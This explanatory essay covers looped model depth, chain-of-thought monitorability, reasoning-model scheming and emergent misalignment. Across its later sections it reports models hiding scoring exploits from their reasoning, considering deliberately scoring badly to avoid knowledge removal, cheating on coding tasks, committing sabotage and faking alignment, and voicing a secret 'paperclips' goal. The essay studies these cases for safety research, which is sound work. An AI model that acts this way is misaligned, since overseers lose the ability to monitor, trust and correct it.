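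Small design choices can move a looped model from the top of the table to the bottom. In Huginn, attention in each loop normally uses what earlier positions computed in the same loop. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Geiping's team also describe a variant that shares these stored results between loops. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop produced at the previous token, so the unreadable path would grow with every token.

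The unit of counting matters as much as the number of loops. Suppose that the 94-layer model has vectors of 4,096 numbers and reads 131,072 tokens. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives 82 operations per layer (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) and 7,708 per forward pass, about 16 times the coarse count. Two loops would exceed the limit of 10,000, and 13 would exceed Roger's. Only the unit has changed, so a threshold set in one unit is meaningless in the other. Ratios between models change much less with the unit, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known one.

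### Whether a limit on depth limits much

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that such thresholds offer much reassurance. He says the circuit complexity specialists he has asked about the argument agree that to get much from a bound on depth, "you have to bound it *very low*". He considers a depth in the hundreds a fake bound. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* interprets this as hundreds of layers rather than elementary operations, since existing models already perform hundreds of operations in a pass.

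The shell game from the background section supports his point. A problem that takes a person many steps in order can take a machine far fewer if it works on all the parts at once. A solver that merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs needs 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. A model with 94 layers has room for 20 rounds, provided training finds this method and each round takes only a few layers.

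Some empirical evidence also supports Irving. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete without a chain of thought. Across open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with completing tasks twice as long. If that held generally, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long (2 is 1.3 to the power of 2.6, and 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6). But the comparison had several confounders, and according to the essay, loops would probably help less than new layers because a loop reuses the same weights.

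Irving's objection weakens any claim that a model is safe because it stays under 100,000 operations, but depth is still useful for comparing models. If two models are trained the same way and one is ten times as deep, the deeper one has more room to reason between words, even if nobody can say what either could do with that room. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only that a chain of thought is probably easier to follow when there is less serial computation between its tokens.

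### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* published an anonymously sourced report on Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report described a looped design similar to Huginn's and said that OpenAI limits use of the design to keep the chain of thought legible. A few hours later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly replied that the computation depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Several of his colleagues said similar things.

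Pachocki does not say in his reply whether Astra loops its layers. He gives its depth as a multiple, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend, but a multiple of GPT-4's depth, which is also secret. If his reply is truthful, it rules out a design like a scaled-up Coconut, because a model that fed vectors forward through a long answer would be hundreds or thousands of times deeper than GPT-4.

All published loop counts for Astra are guesses by outsiders. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four. It assumes that the block of layers Astra repeats is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, though probably at least half as deep. A block half as deep as GPT-4 would reach twice GPT-4's depth after four loops, while one as deep as GPT-4 would reach it after two. Sheffield and colleagues compare Astra with its immediate predecessors. They think it plausible that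 those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or a little shallower, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. That would be a large increase by the standards of recent years, though small on the scale of the table above.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* goes further than either and states as fact that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each token. It also says that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had been raising concerns about this change. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had earlier backed Pachocki's figure in public. They could accept the figure for today's model and still worry about where the design leads. OpenAI says it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part.

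Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, welcomed Pachocki's statement but asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training, and whether it would then perform better. The present depth might be only a setting that OpenAI can change. He also asked whether Astra shows an unusually large jump in what it can do without writing, and whether its design makes it natural to scale up depth enormously in a later model.

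The worry about the dial applies only to loops. A 32-layer model that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and no one has given a reason why it should be harder to monitor. The essay's author guesses it may even be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights limits what the model can express. But a developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to run the extra layers throughout training and cannot add more afterwards. A looped model could be trained with few loops and run with many later. Geiping and colleagues did something like this when they trained Huginn with about 32 loops on average and then ran it with 64.

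More loops may not be worth the extra compute. The gains shrank quickly in the looped models of the previous section, and Loopie's developers settled on two loops. If the same holds at the size of Astra, developers could add loops but would have little reason to. However, all the evidence comes from models with at most 20 billion weights, so it only weakly supports predictions about frontier systems. Greenblatt said he would be much less concerned if extra loops turned out not to help.

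OpenAI reports a clear decline in monitorability for Astra, but the cause is uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. The decline has since continued. OpenAI says in documentation quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitoring the chain of thought works less well for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in some tests.

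### Control over the chain of thought

Depth describes how much a model could compute without writing. OpenAI also publishes a behavioural measure, chain-of-thought controllability, which is the share of tasks on which a model follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of a genetics question that the model has to answer without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is good news for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because it suggests that what the model writes is hard to separate from how it solves the task.

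In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 0.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking only 0.3 per cent for chains of 10,000 characters. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, wrote in its reasoning that it had broken the instruction, and then used the word four more times.

Astra's score is much higher, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These three results are comparable with each other but not with the figures from early in the year, because 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens and models score lower on longer chains.

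Models without any reported loops have also scored high, so the jump may not be a sign of Astra's reported loops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, reached 36.1 per cent in the study that introduced the measure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) says that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has greater control than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist. This is a forum comment, and Google does not publish the model's design, so it proves little about architecture, but it does suggest that the trait can appear without being measured.

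A model that can keep a word out of its reasoning may still need the written text as working memory. It might avoid "chromosome" by writing "the structure that carries the genes" and depend on that sentence just as much. High controllability therefore does not show that a model has moved its reasoning into vectors, but it does give an observer less reason to infer that something missing from the text is also missing from the computation. According to Inc. Russia's report on OpenAI's later research, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor in some tests, and the ability to alter a chain of thought does not prove an intention to deceive.

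### Writing less without a new architecture

When Pachocki gave his figure for Astra's depth, he added that chain-of-thought monitoring was "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that did not depend on architecture. OpenAI set out those reasons on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect controllability and a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

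Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring, so the finding is unwelcome to the company and there is little reason to suspect that it exaggerated.

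The November summary's finding that reinforcement learning can increase control seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier work. In March, OpenAI reported that controllability rises with model size but falls quickly with more post-training. According to The Decoder's account of the same study, it fell by more than a factor of ten when open models were trained on problems with checkable answers. The November summary doesn't claim that reinforcement learning always increases control, so both findings may be correct for different models or kinds of training. Neither shows that more reinforcement learning will always change controllability in the same direction.

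Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on silent reasoning, and a model may use very little of what its layers allow. Pretraining can therefore affect how much a model reasons silently without changing the limit. For example, a weak model asked for 17 × 24 has to write out partial products. A stronger model with the same number of layers may have learned to compute them internally, without writing them out.

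OpenAI measures pretraining progress by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*(next token) on text held back from training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. With natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. He warns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, which may distort the comparison.

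Astra thus arrived while pretraining was improving, and it may also have had a deeper architecture. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to its weaker reliance on written reasoning. It would be a mistake to conclude from the change in behaviour alone that the model must reason in long chains of vectors.

Developers can also directly train a model to skip the written steps. Hao and colleagues did this with GPT-2, deleting the steps and putting nothing in their place. The model did well on the logic puzzles but lost half its accuracy in mathematics. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the same kind of method and point out that it leaves depth unchanged, because the model only learns to fit more of the work into the same forward pass.

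Companies have a commercial reason to build models that write less of their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. A company that answers millions of requests saves money and time with shorter chains, whether or not anyone there wants less readable models.

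Training can also make a chain of thought less informative without removing it. Cheng quotes an example from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, training put pressure on the reasoning text itself, and the share of the model's exploits of scoring flaws that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Words associated with such exploits became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of them in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its exploits about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison suggests that the change came from the pressure on the text and not from the architecture.

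Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. They tested it on three models. Earlier training had made these models' reasoning less informative, in one case by compressing the chain of thought, and the extra stage improved monitoring in all three. It also helped observers predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded in this way. Such a reward encourages a model to write down what it is doing, but it cannot make the writing necessary for reaching the answer. A frontier model that solves most of a problem within one forward pass would be a harder test.

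## Why written reasoning might keep goals human

A model that writes out its reasoning mostly uses words and patterns it learned from people, and some safety researchers think this also affects the goals it forms. The human prior is the tendency, learned from predicting human text, to reason with human concepts and in human patterns. A model with a strong human prior may still have bad goals, but they would be the kind of goals people have, and it would pursue them in ways people can recognise.

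### Three ways human language could shape goals

Pretraining gives a model concepts and characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. Later training can build on characters the model has already learned instead of creating an agent from nothing.

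Reasoning in text could make small departures from human reasoning less likely to build up over thousands of steps. Even if the computation inside a forward pass is unlike human thought, the next pass starts from a word with an ordinary meaning, and the model's predictions about what follows are learned largely from human text.

People can also read the reasoning and change the training when they see something wrong. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues on a coding model that sometimes cheated. They caught about 60 per cent of its most common tricks when they looked only at the code, and 95 per cent when they also read its reasoning. A developer who sees the cheating can fix the scoring before the cheating becomes more common. But the essay warns that developers who fix only the problems they can see may end up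 with models whose problems no longer show in their reasoning.

The learned characters are stored in the weights, so they could still influence a model that didn't write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, though, there would be no bottleneck and nothing for people to read.

### Fabien Roger's argument

Fabien Roger made the fullest case for the human prior in November 2025, in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*. He begins with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that knows a great deal about AI training, can reason for a very long time and sometimes exploits flaws in its scoring. In 2022 he might have thought there was a real chance that such a model would scheme, but R1's reasoning on ordinary training tasks shows no sign of it. The same is true of R1-Zero, a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning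 to look harmless.

Roger's first premise is that most of what a reasoning model knows comes from pretraining. He gauges this by how much text it takes to pass on what a model has learned. A few megabytes of transcripts from a reasoning model are enough to teach its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, to reason in the same way. They would not be enough for a network with random weights, which would have to learn everything that terabytes of trained weights contain. Reinforcement learning therefore adds much less than pretraining, and the model's reasoning stays fairly close to how a person would solve the problem.

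Reinforcement learning mostly adds skill. Roger guesses that R1 was already trying as hard as it could after 10 of its 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning which methods work in mathematics. Getting it to try hard may have taken only a few kilobytes of information.

Roger then argues that human-like reasoning makes a benign, task-focused character more likely than a schemer. Human text contains many people who work hard on a maths problem because they want to solve it, and hardly any who do so as cover for a secret long-term plan. An alien mind could in principle produce the same text, but it would be very unlikely to write human-like steps every time. Roger accepts that the forward pass itself is alien, but he thinks this matters little because dangerous scheming probably takes more sequential steps than one pass contains and so has to rely on the written reasoning.

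Short and long reasoning also share the same weights. Training could give a model one personality for quick answers and another for long deliberation, but Roger expects them to be similar unless something makes them differ. Good behaviour in short answers, which people can check easily, should then carry over to long reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* concludes from the same fact that a model that learns not to say harmful things in its answers may also learn not to write them in its reasoning, even while it considers them. Both effects are plausible, and they look the same to someone who sees only the model's text.

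The last premise concerns rewards. Training reinforces scheming only if figuring out how the grader works earns more reward than just doing the task. Roger thinks current models would struggle to figure that out, so training can more easily strengthen a character that tries hard in the right way.

This premise carries more of the argument than the small size of the information does. In terms of odds:

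```
odds of a schemer after training
    = odds before training × how strongly the rewards favour schemers
```

Suppose that pretraining makes a task-focused character 1,000 times as likely as a schemer. Rewards that favoured schemers by a factor of 1,000 would make the two equally likely, and that takes only about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Roger himself says that megabytes are enough to produce a human-like schemer, and a single megabyte holds 8 million bits. But if the two characters earn the same reward, the odds from pretraining stay the same.

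He calls the step about human-like reasoning weak as a forecast, because it depends on how future models are built, but very relevant to why R1 doesn't scheme. That step and the other considerations lowered his estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25 to about 15 per cent.

### Six predictions

Roger turns his argument into predictions that researchers could test. His probabilities are for the results of a well-run experiment, and he is often more confident of the general claim behind a prediction.

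| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| If a model already schemes, as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had will not remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty for long reasoning | 75% |
| If a model already tries to guess how it is graded, reinforcement learning will soon make the guesses mostly correct, but won't make its reasoning look much more malicious | 75% |
| People can turn the reasoning into readable text about every 1,000 serial steps, train on the result and keep performance high | 80% for all current models; 50% for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold |
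| Teaching a model to be nice without reasoning and to scheme with it takes at least 1.5 times as many examples as training it in one mode only | 80% |
| Telling a model to think about the process behind its training data won't make it learn from fewer examples | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro can tell what at least 99% of chains of thought are about, for ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026 and not deliberately made harder to read | 70% |

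If the first prediction is right, training would not correct a model that had somehow started to scheme, so safety would depend on the model's starting point.

The prediction about 1,000 steps could come true even for a model that thinks in a private code and only occasionally has to pass through plain language. Roger does not define a step, but in today's models it is most naturally one token. For the 94-layer model in the previous section, 1,000 tokens take about 470,000 serial operations, well above Roger's limit of 100,000 for a model that still relies mainly on text.

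### How narrow training brings out a whole character

If models build on characters from pretraining, training one habit should also bring out other traits of the kind of person who has it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call this idea the persona selection model. They predict that training on a response will make the model more like the sort of character who would give it.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For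 each field they generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

They then gave each trained model 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong answers gave such responses whichever field the training covered, while models trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

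Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment spread again. A reward is a single number per attempt, so it can't specify a malicious character in detail. The researchers suggest that training instead drew on something the model already represented. Some of these models wrote in their chains of thought about playing a "bad boy" persona.

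The researchers found that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and added each one to the original model's vectors to test its effect. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

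The most powerful of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad examples. It was already more active when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

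The context of the training examples matters as much as their content. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the model learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who explicitly asked for it, and the broad misalignment disappeared. A programmer who writes flawed code on request is following instructions, while one who slips it in unasked is probably careless or malicious. The difference in results is hard to explain without assuming that the model infers something about the character who is answering.

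Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked at when such characters form. They took 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, during pretraining. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) they had the model write text that showed the trait and text that showed its opposite. The difference between the average internal vectors gave them a direction *v*, which they could add to the residual stream *h* while the model was writing:

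```
v  =  average h with the trait  −  average h with its opposite
h  ←  h + c × μ × v / |v|
```

Here *c* sets the strength of the push and *μ* is the typical length of *h*. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour took much longer than evil to become strong. Directions from early snapshots still steered the finished model. Training on preferences between answers did most to suppress the evil and sycophantic traits. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made little further difference, which fits Roger's view that it mainly teaches skill. A repeat on a second open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

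### How far the evidence goes

The effect is real but less uniform than the early experiments suggested. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and adding just one of them produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same documents did. The model apparently has to learn to answer as a bad character, not just train on text about one.

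Some results depend on details of the training data. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent with only 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that a model can easily return to its usual character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow training affects behaviour so broadly.

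Another result limits the persona explanation. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code using small add-on weight matrices. The rank of these matrices determines how many independent directions training can change the model in. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose responses fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. The model apparently took on a general bad character when training could change it in only a few directions, but learned just the narrow habit of writing insecure code as that limit was relaxed. Large-scale reinforcement learning can change a model in many directions, so it may rely less on ready-made characters than these experiments suggest.

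Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They point out that networks with no human data have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so purposeful behaviour doesn't require a human character. They expect that far more training after pretraining could make models less like their pretrained versions. But developers scaled up that training a great deal in 2025, and the researchers did not notice their account becoming less reliable.

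One commenter on Roger's post objects that human-sounding text is only the "frosting" on a non-verbal "cake", since models do even simple addition by strange internal methods. Roger replies that the steps inside a forward pass need not be human-like as long as the chain of thought is. He concedes that a chain of thought could in principle work unlike human reasoning, perhaps by copying a useful structure from computer code, but he knows of no example. His reply depends on his assumption that a single forward pass is too short for serious planning, and the studies of silent reasoning in the previous section make that less certain for newer models.

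### Human vices

The human prior includes lying, cruelty, revenge and everything else people write about, along with their stories about machines. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training ever rewarded that goal. The model had learned it from what people write about AI.

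They reply that familiar vices are easier to deal with than alien drives. If a model turns dangerous out of ambition, paranoia or resentment, researchers can look for internal features that respond to those traits in human text. This helps them detect a bad goal, but it doesn't make the goal less likely.

A good character may not be very stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the helpful default character of several models to one direction in their internal vectors and finds that certain ordinary conversations can move a model away from that character.

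The vices also expose a gap in Roger's premise about rewards. He asks whether rewards favour schemers directly, but emergent misalignment suggests they could also do so indirectly, by favouring cheating and so turning the model into the kind of character who cheats. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It showed no broad misalignment on their main test, but it deceived users more often and did more to undermine oversight. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a stronger result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Their model learned to exploit its scoring in realistic training, then committed sabotage and faked agreement with its training. A human prior can therefore make scheming more likely when developers reward the wrong behaviour, because dishonest habits tend to go together in human text.

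### When written reasoning becomes hard to read

Some models that write out their reasoning have moved away from ordinary language. One published chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In October 2025, Jose reported that leading reasoning models sometimes produce apparently meaningless passages in otherwise sound reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) says Jose also found that removing these passages made the models considerably less accurate. The models therefore seem to use the passages, although deleting part of a text can also disrupt a model because the remaining text looks unfamiliar.

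Sullivan and Koller offer an explanation. They define language drift as the average distance between what a person would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes:

```
drift = average over prompts x of  KL( human text given x ‖ model text given x )
```

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, can measure how far a model's reasoning drifts from human writing. Training a model to copy worked examples limits this drift because the examples are fixed, but training that rewards only the final answer sets no limit, because readable and unreadable reasoning earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer.

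Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can achieve. They conclude that readable reasoning will make models perform worse, which is more than the proof supports. Its measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that wrote perfect English and was always certain of the right answer would count as infinitely far from people, because people make mistakes. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-style reasoning followed by correct answers would mean that the words had changed their meaning. However, people solve hard problems some of the time, and a model could write the successful kind of reasoning more often without changing what the words mean.

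Their experiments are more informative. The researchers trained three small models on grade-school maths, both by copying solutions and by rewarding correct answers, with five runs of each. Other models then read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed the answer it was leading to. Reward training made the solutions of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than copying did, but not those of Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so it mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to find new methods, and their separately trained copies had more trouble reading one another's solutions. Roger's argument is therefore strongest where training only draws out what a model already knows, and weaker where a task requires something new. None of the small models' reasoning became as hard to read as o3's, and the experiments used a single set of problems.

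Models can become more capable without their reasoning becoming harder to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how much parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models helped weaker models. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, while GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in usefulness. The reasoning of OpenAI's models also became easier to read after o3, which *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* takes as a sign that the company corrected the problem.

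The effect of illegible text on goals depends on why the text is illegible. Roger guesses that o3 often uses odd words for ordinary things, such as "illusion" for an earlier mistake. If so, the reasoning is harder for people to read, but the model is still thinking familiar thoughts. If training instead gives words new meanings not found in human writing, putting the reasoning into words no longer returns it to human patterns, and the text bottleneck loses its effect on goals too. A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning replied to Roger that its unusual words changed meaning with context, and that the team spent a lot of time debating what the model meant.

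### A model that reasoned about its grader

The same researcher disputed Roger's claim that models don't try to work out how they are graded. In one OpenAI training run, a late version of the model explicitly tried to work out how it was being graded, at length and in many different environments. Its awareness of its own situation increased sharply during reinforcement learning, and its reasoning became harder to read.

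Roger answered that the examples came from tasks designed to tempt models into breaking rules, and he limited his claim to regular training environments. The researcher pointed to a test that gave the model no goal. The model came across a document saying that a high score would block its release and lead to the removal of some of its knowledge, and it considered scoring badly on purpose. Roger counted such observations among the biggest evidence for scheming, but still thought models behave this way mainly when something in the task draws attention to the option.

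The two also explain R1's good behaviour differently. Roger attributes it to the largely benign habits models learn from human text. The researcher thinks models already have the awareness and the interest in rewards that scheming requires, and lack only hidden long-term goals, because developers do not yet often train them on long tasks. If Roger is right, models whose reasoning stays human-like should remain mostly task-focused as training tasks get longer, whereas the researcher's explanation implies that long tasks could give models the missing goals even while they still reason in words.

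## Whether removing the written step loosens the human prior

The case for thinking that vector reasoning changes a model's goals has four premises:

1. A model frames its goals in the concepts it reasons with.
2. Having to put its reasoning into words helps to keep those concepts human.
3. Without that requirement, training can reshape the concepts.
4. Reshaped concepts make goals far from what the developers intended more likely.

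None of the four is about whether anyone can read the reasoning. A model's reasoning could become completely unreadable and the model could still keep all its goals, so evidence that vectors are hard to read does not support this argument.

### Concepts limit which goals can form

A coding agent can aim to make a program work only if it can tell a working program from one that merely passes its tests. Carlsmith discusses a simple picture in which a model has a store of concepts and its goal is a pointer to one of them. Singling out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits, a tiny amount of information for a model with a trillion weights. If the picture is roughly right, a concept that is hard to learn is easy to make into a goal once the model has it, and a concept that no person has could become a goal as easily as honesty could. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on the picture.

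Much of what models do may not come from a single goal of this kind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at the task, and attributes much of their behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training. That jumble can change while the model's concepts stay the same, so the concepts don't determine which goals form. They do limit which goals can form, because each motivation has to respond to something the model can represent. A model with no grasp of what a user really wants, for example, cannot pursue it.

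### What the text bottleneck adds

A model learns human concepts in pretraining, before it writes its first chain of thought, and those concepts remain in its weights when it stops reasoning in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, from the research group Aether, notes that some people report having no inner monologue, and it quotes Einstein saying that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. These people's goals are as human as anyone's. The parallel is rough, because they also have human bodies and upbringings, while a model has only its training.

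The written step may matter more for keeping concepts human than for creating them. The Aether essay mentions that separate words may be easier to correct than continuous thoughts. Suppose a model's vector for "invoice" is slightly off. If the model writes the word, the next forward pass starts from the standard vector for "invoice", so the word doesn't carry the deviation forward. In a chain of vectors, the deviation carries over to the next step. A shift of 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, would add up to 10 after 1,000 steps.

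Real networks are more complicated than this. Huginn's loop removes most of the noise in its starting state without generating any text, and attention passes full vectors between positions even in models that write out their reasoning. Writing also corrects only deviations within a single answer. It doesn't correct changes that reinforcement learning makes to what a word means to the model.

Human concepts do not guarantee good behaviour either. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that strengthening a model's written reasoning, through prompts or training, can make it more willing to comply with malicious requests. Training on mathematics changed the neurons most important for safety more than it changed a set of control neurons. These models reasoned in words throughout, so the language bottleneck did not protect them.

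### Would training reinvent human concepts?

A model might end up with human concepts even if nothing forced it to use words. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different learners will find many of the same concepts because the world makes them useful. For example, trees have a lot in common, so anything that has to predict what happens in a forest benefits from having the concept "tree".

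*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) gives the idea some empirical support. It compares which items different networks represent as similar, and finds that better language models match vision models more closely on paired images and captions. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot or a little. The networks had also learned from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so the match could come partly from the human choices in the data. The result does not show that a network trained mainly on task rewards would arrive at the same concepts.

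The hypothesis is also more convincing for concepts like "tree" than for the ones that matter most here, such as "honest", "with permission" and "what the customer meant", which depend on what people care about. A model that works with people will probably need these concepts to predict what people do, but it can have an accurate concept of permission without having the goal of acting only with permission.

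*Reflections on Neuralese* uses geometry to argue the opposite. The vectors for existing words fill very little of the space available to a model, which leaves room for useful concepts that would be hard to put into words. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* goes further, drawing on ideas about how languages and cultures evolve to warn that a powerful private notation may drift quickly away from human concepts. But room for new concepts is not evidence that training will produce them, and a model that starts from human text already has many concepts that work.

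A model that has to produce text also pays a price for thinking in very different terms. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that useful models have to write essays, emails and code, so one with unfamiliar concepts must keep translating them. If its concepts are close to ordinary language, it has less to gain from hidden reasoning in the first place. A simple formula shows when this price matters:

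```
net gain from private concepts = n × b − m × c
```

Here *n* is the number of hidden steps, *b* the average gain per step, *m* the number of words in the output and *c* the penalty for translating each word. The pressure to stay close to language is strong for a model that writes a 2,000-word essay after 100 hidden steps, and almost absent for one that takes 10,000 hidden steps to reach a three-digit answer. The need to produce text therefore protects human concepts least in long reasoning with short, checkable answers, which is what much of today's reinforcement learning rewards.

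### The training signal matters more than the vectors

How far concepts can drift depends on what the vectors are trained to do, which differs a great deal across the three main kinds of training.

| What trains the vectors | What keeps them near human concepts | How they could drift |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps, removed in stages | They must help predict the remaining human-style steps | Any vector that helps will do, and the last stage leaves only the answer |
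| Next-token prediction | They must lead to the next word of mostly human text | The computation between words can take any form that predicts well |
| Long reinforcement learning on outcomes | Mainly what the weights retain from pretraining | A human-like step and an alien one earn the same reward if the answer is the same |

The pull towards human concepts should be weakest when a model reasons in long chains of vectors, training scores only a short final answer, and the task needs methods that people never wrote down. Modelling human thought helps with next-token prediction because the correct answer is usually a word some person chose, but an outcome reward doesn't favour it in this way. The pull also depends on how much outcome-based training the model gets. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation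 for pretraining as for later training, while xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts.

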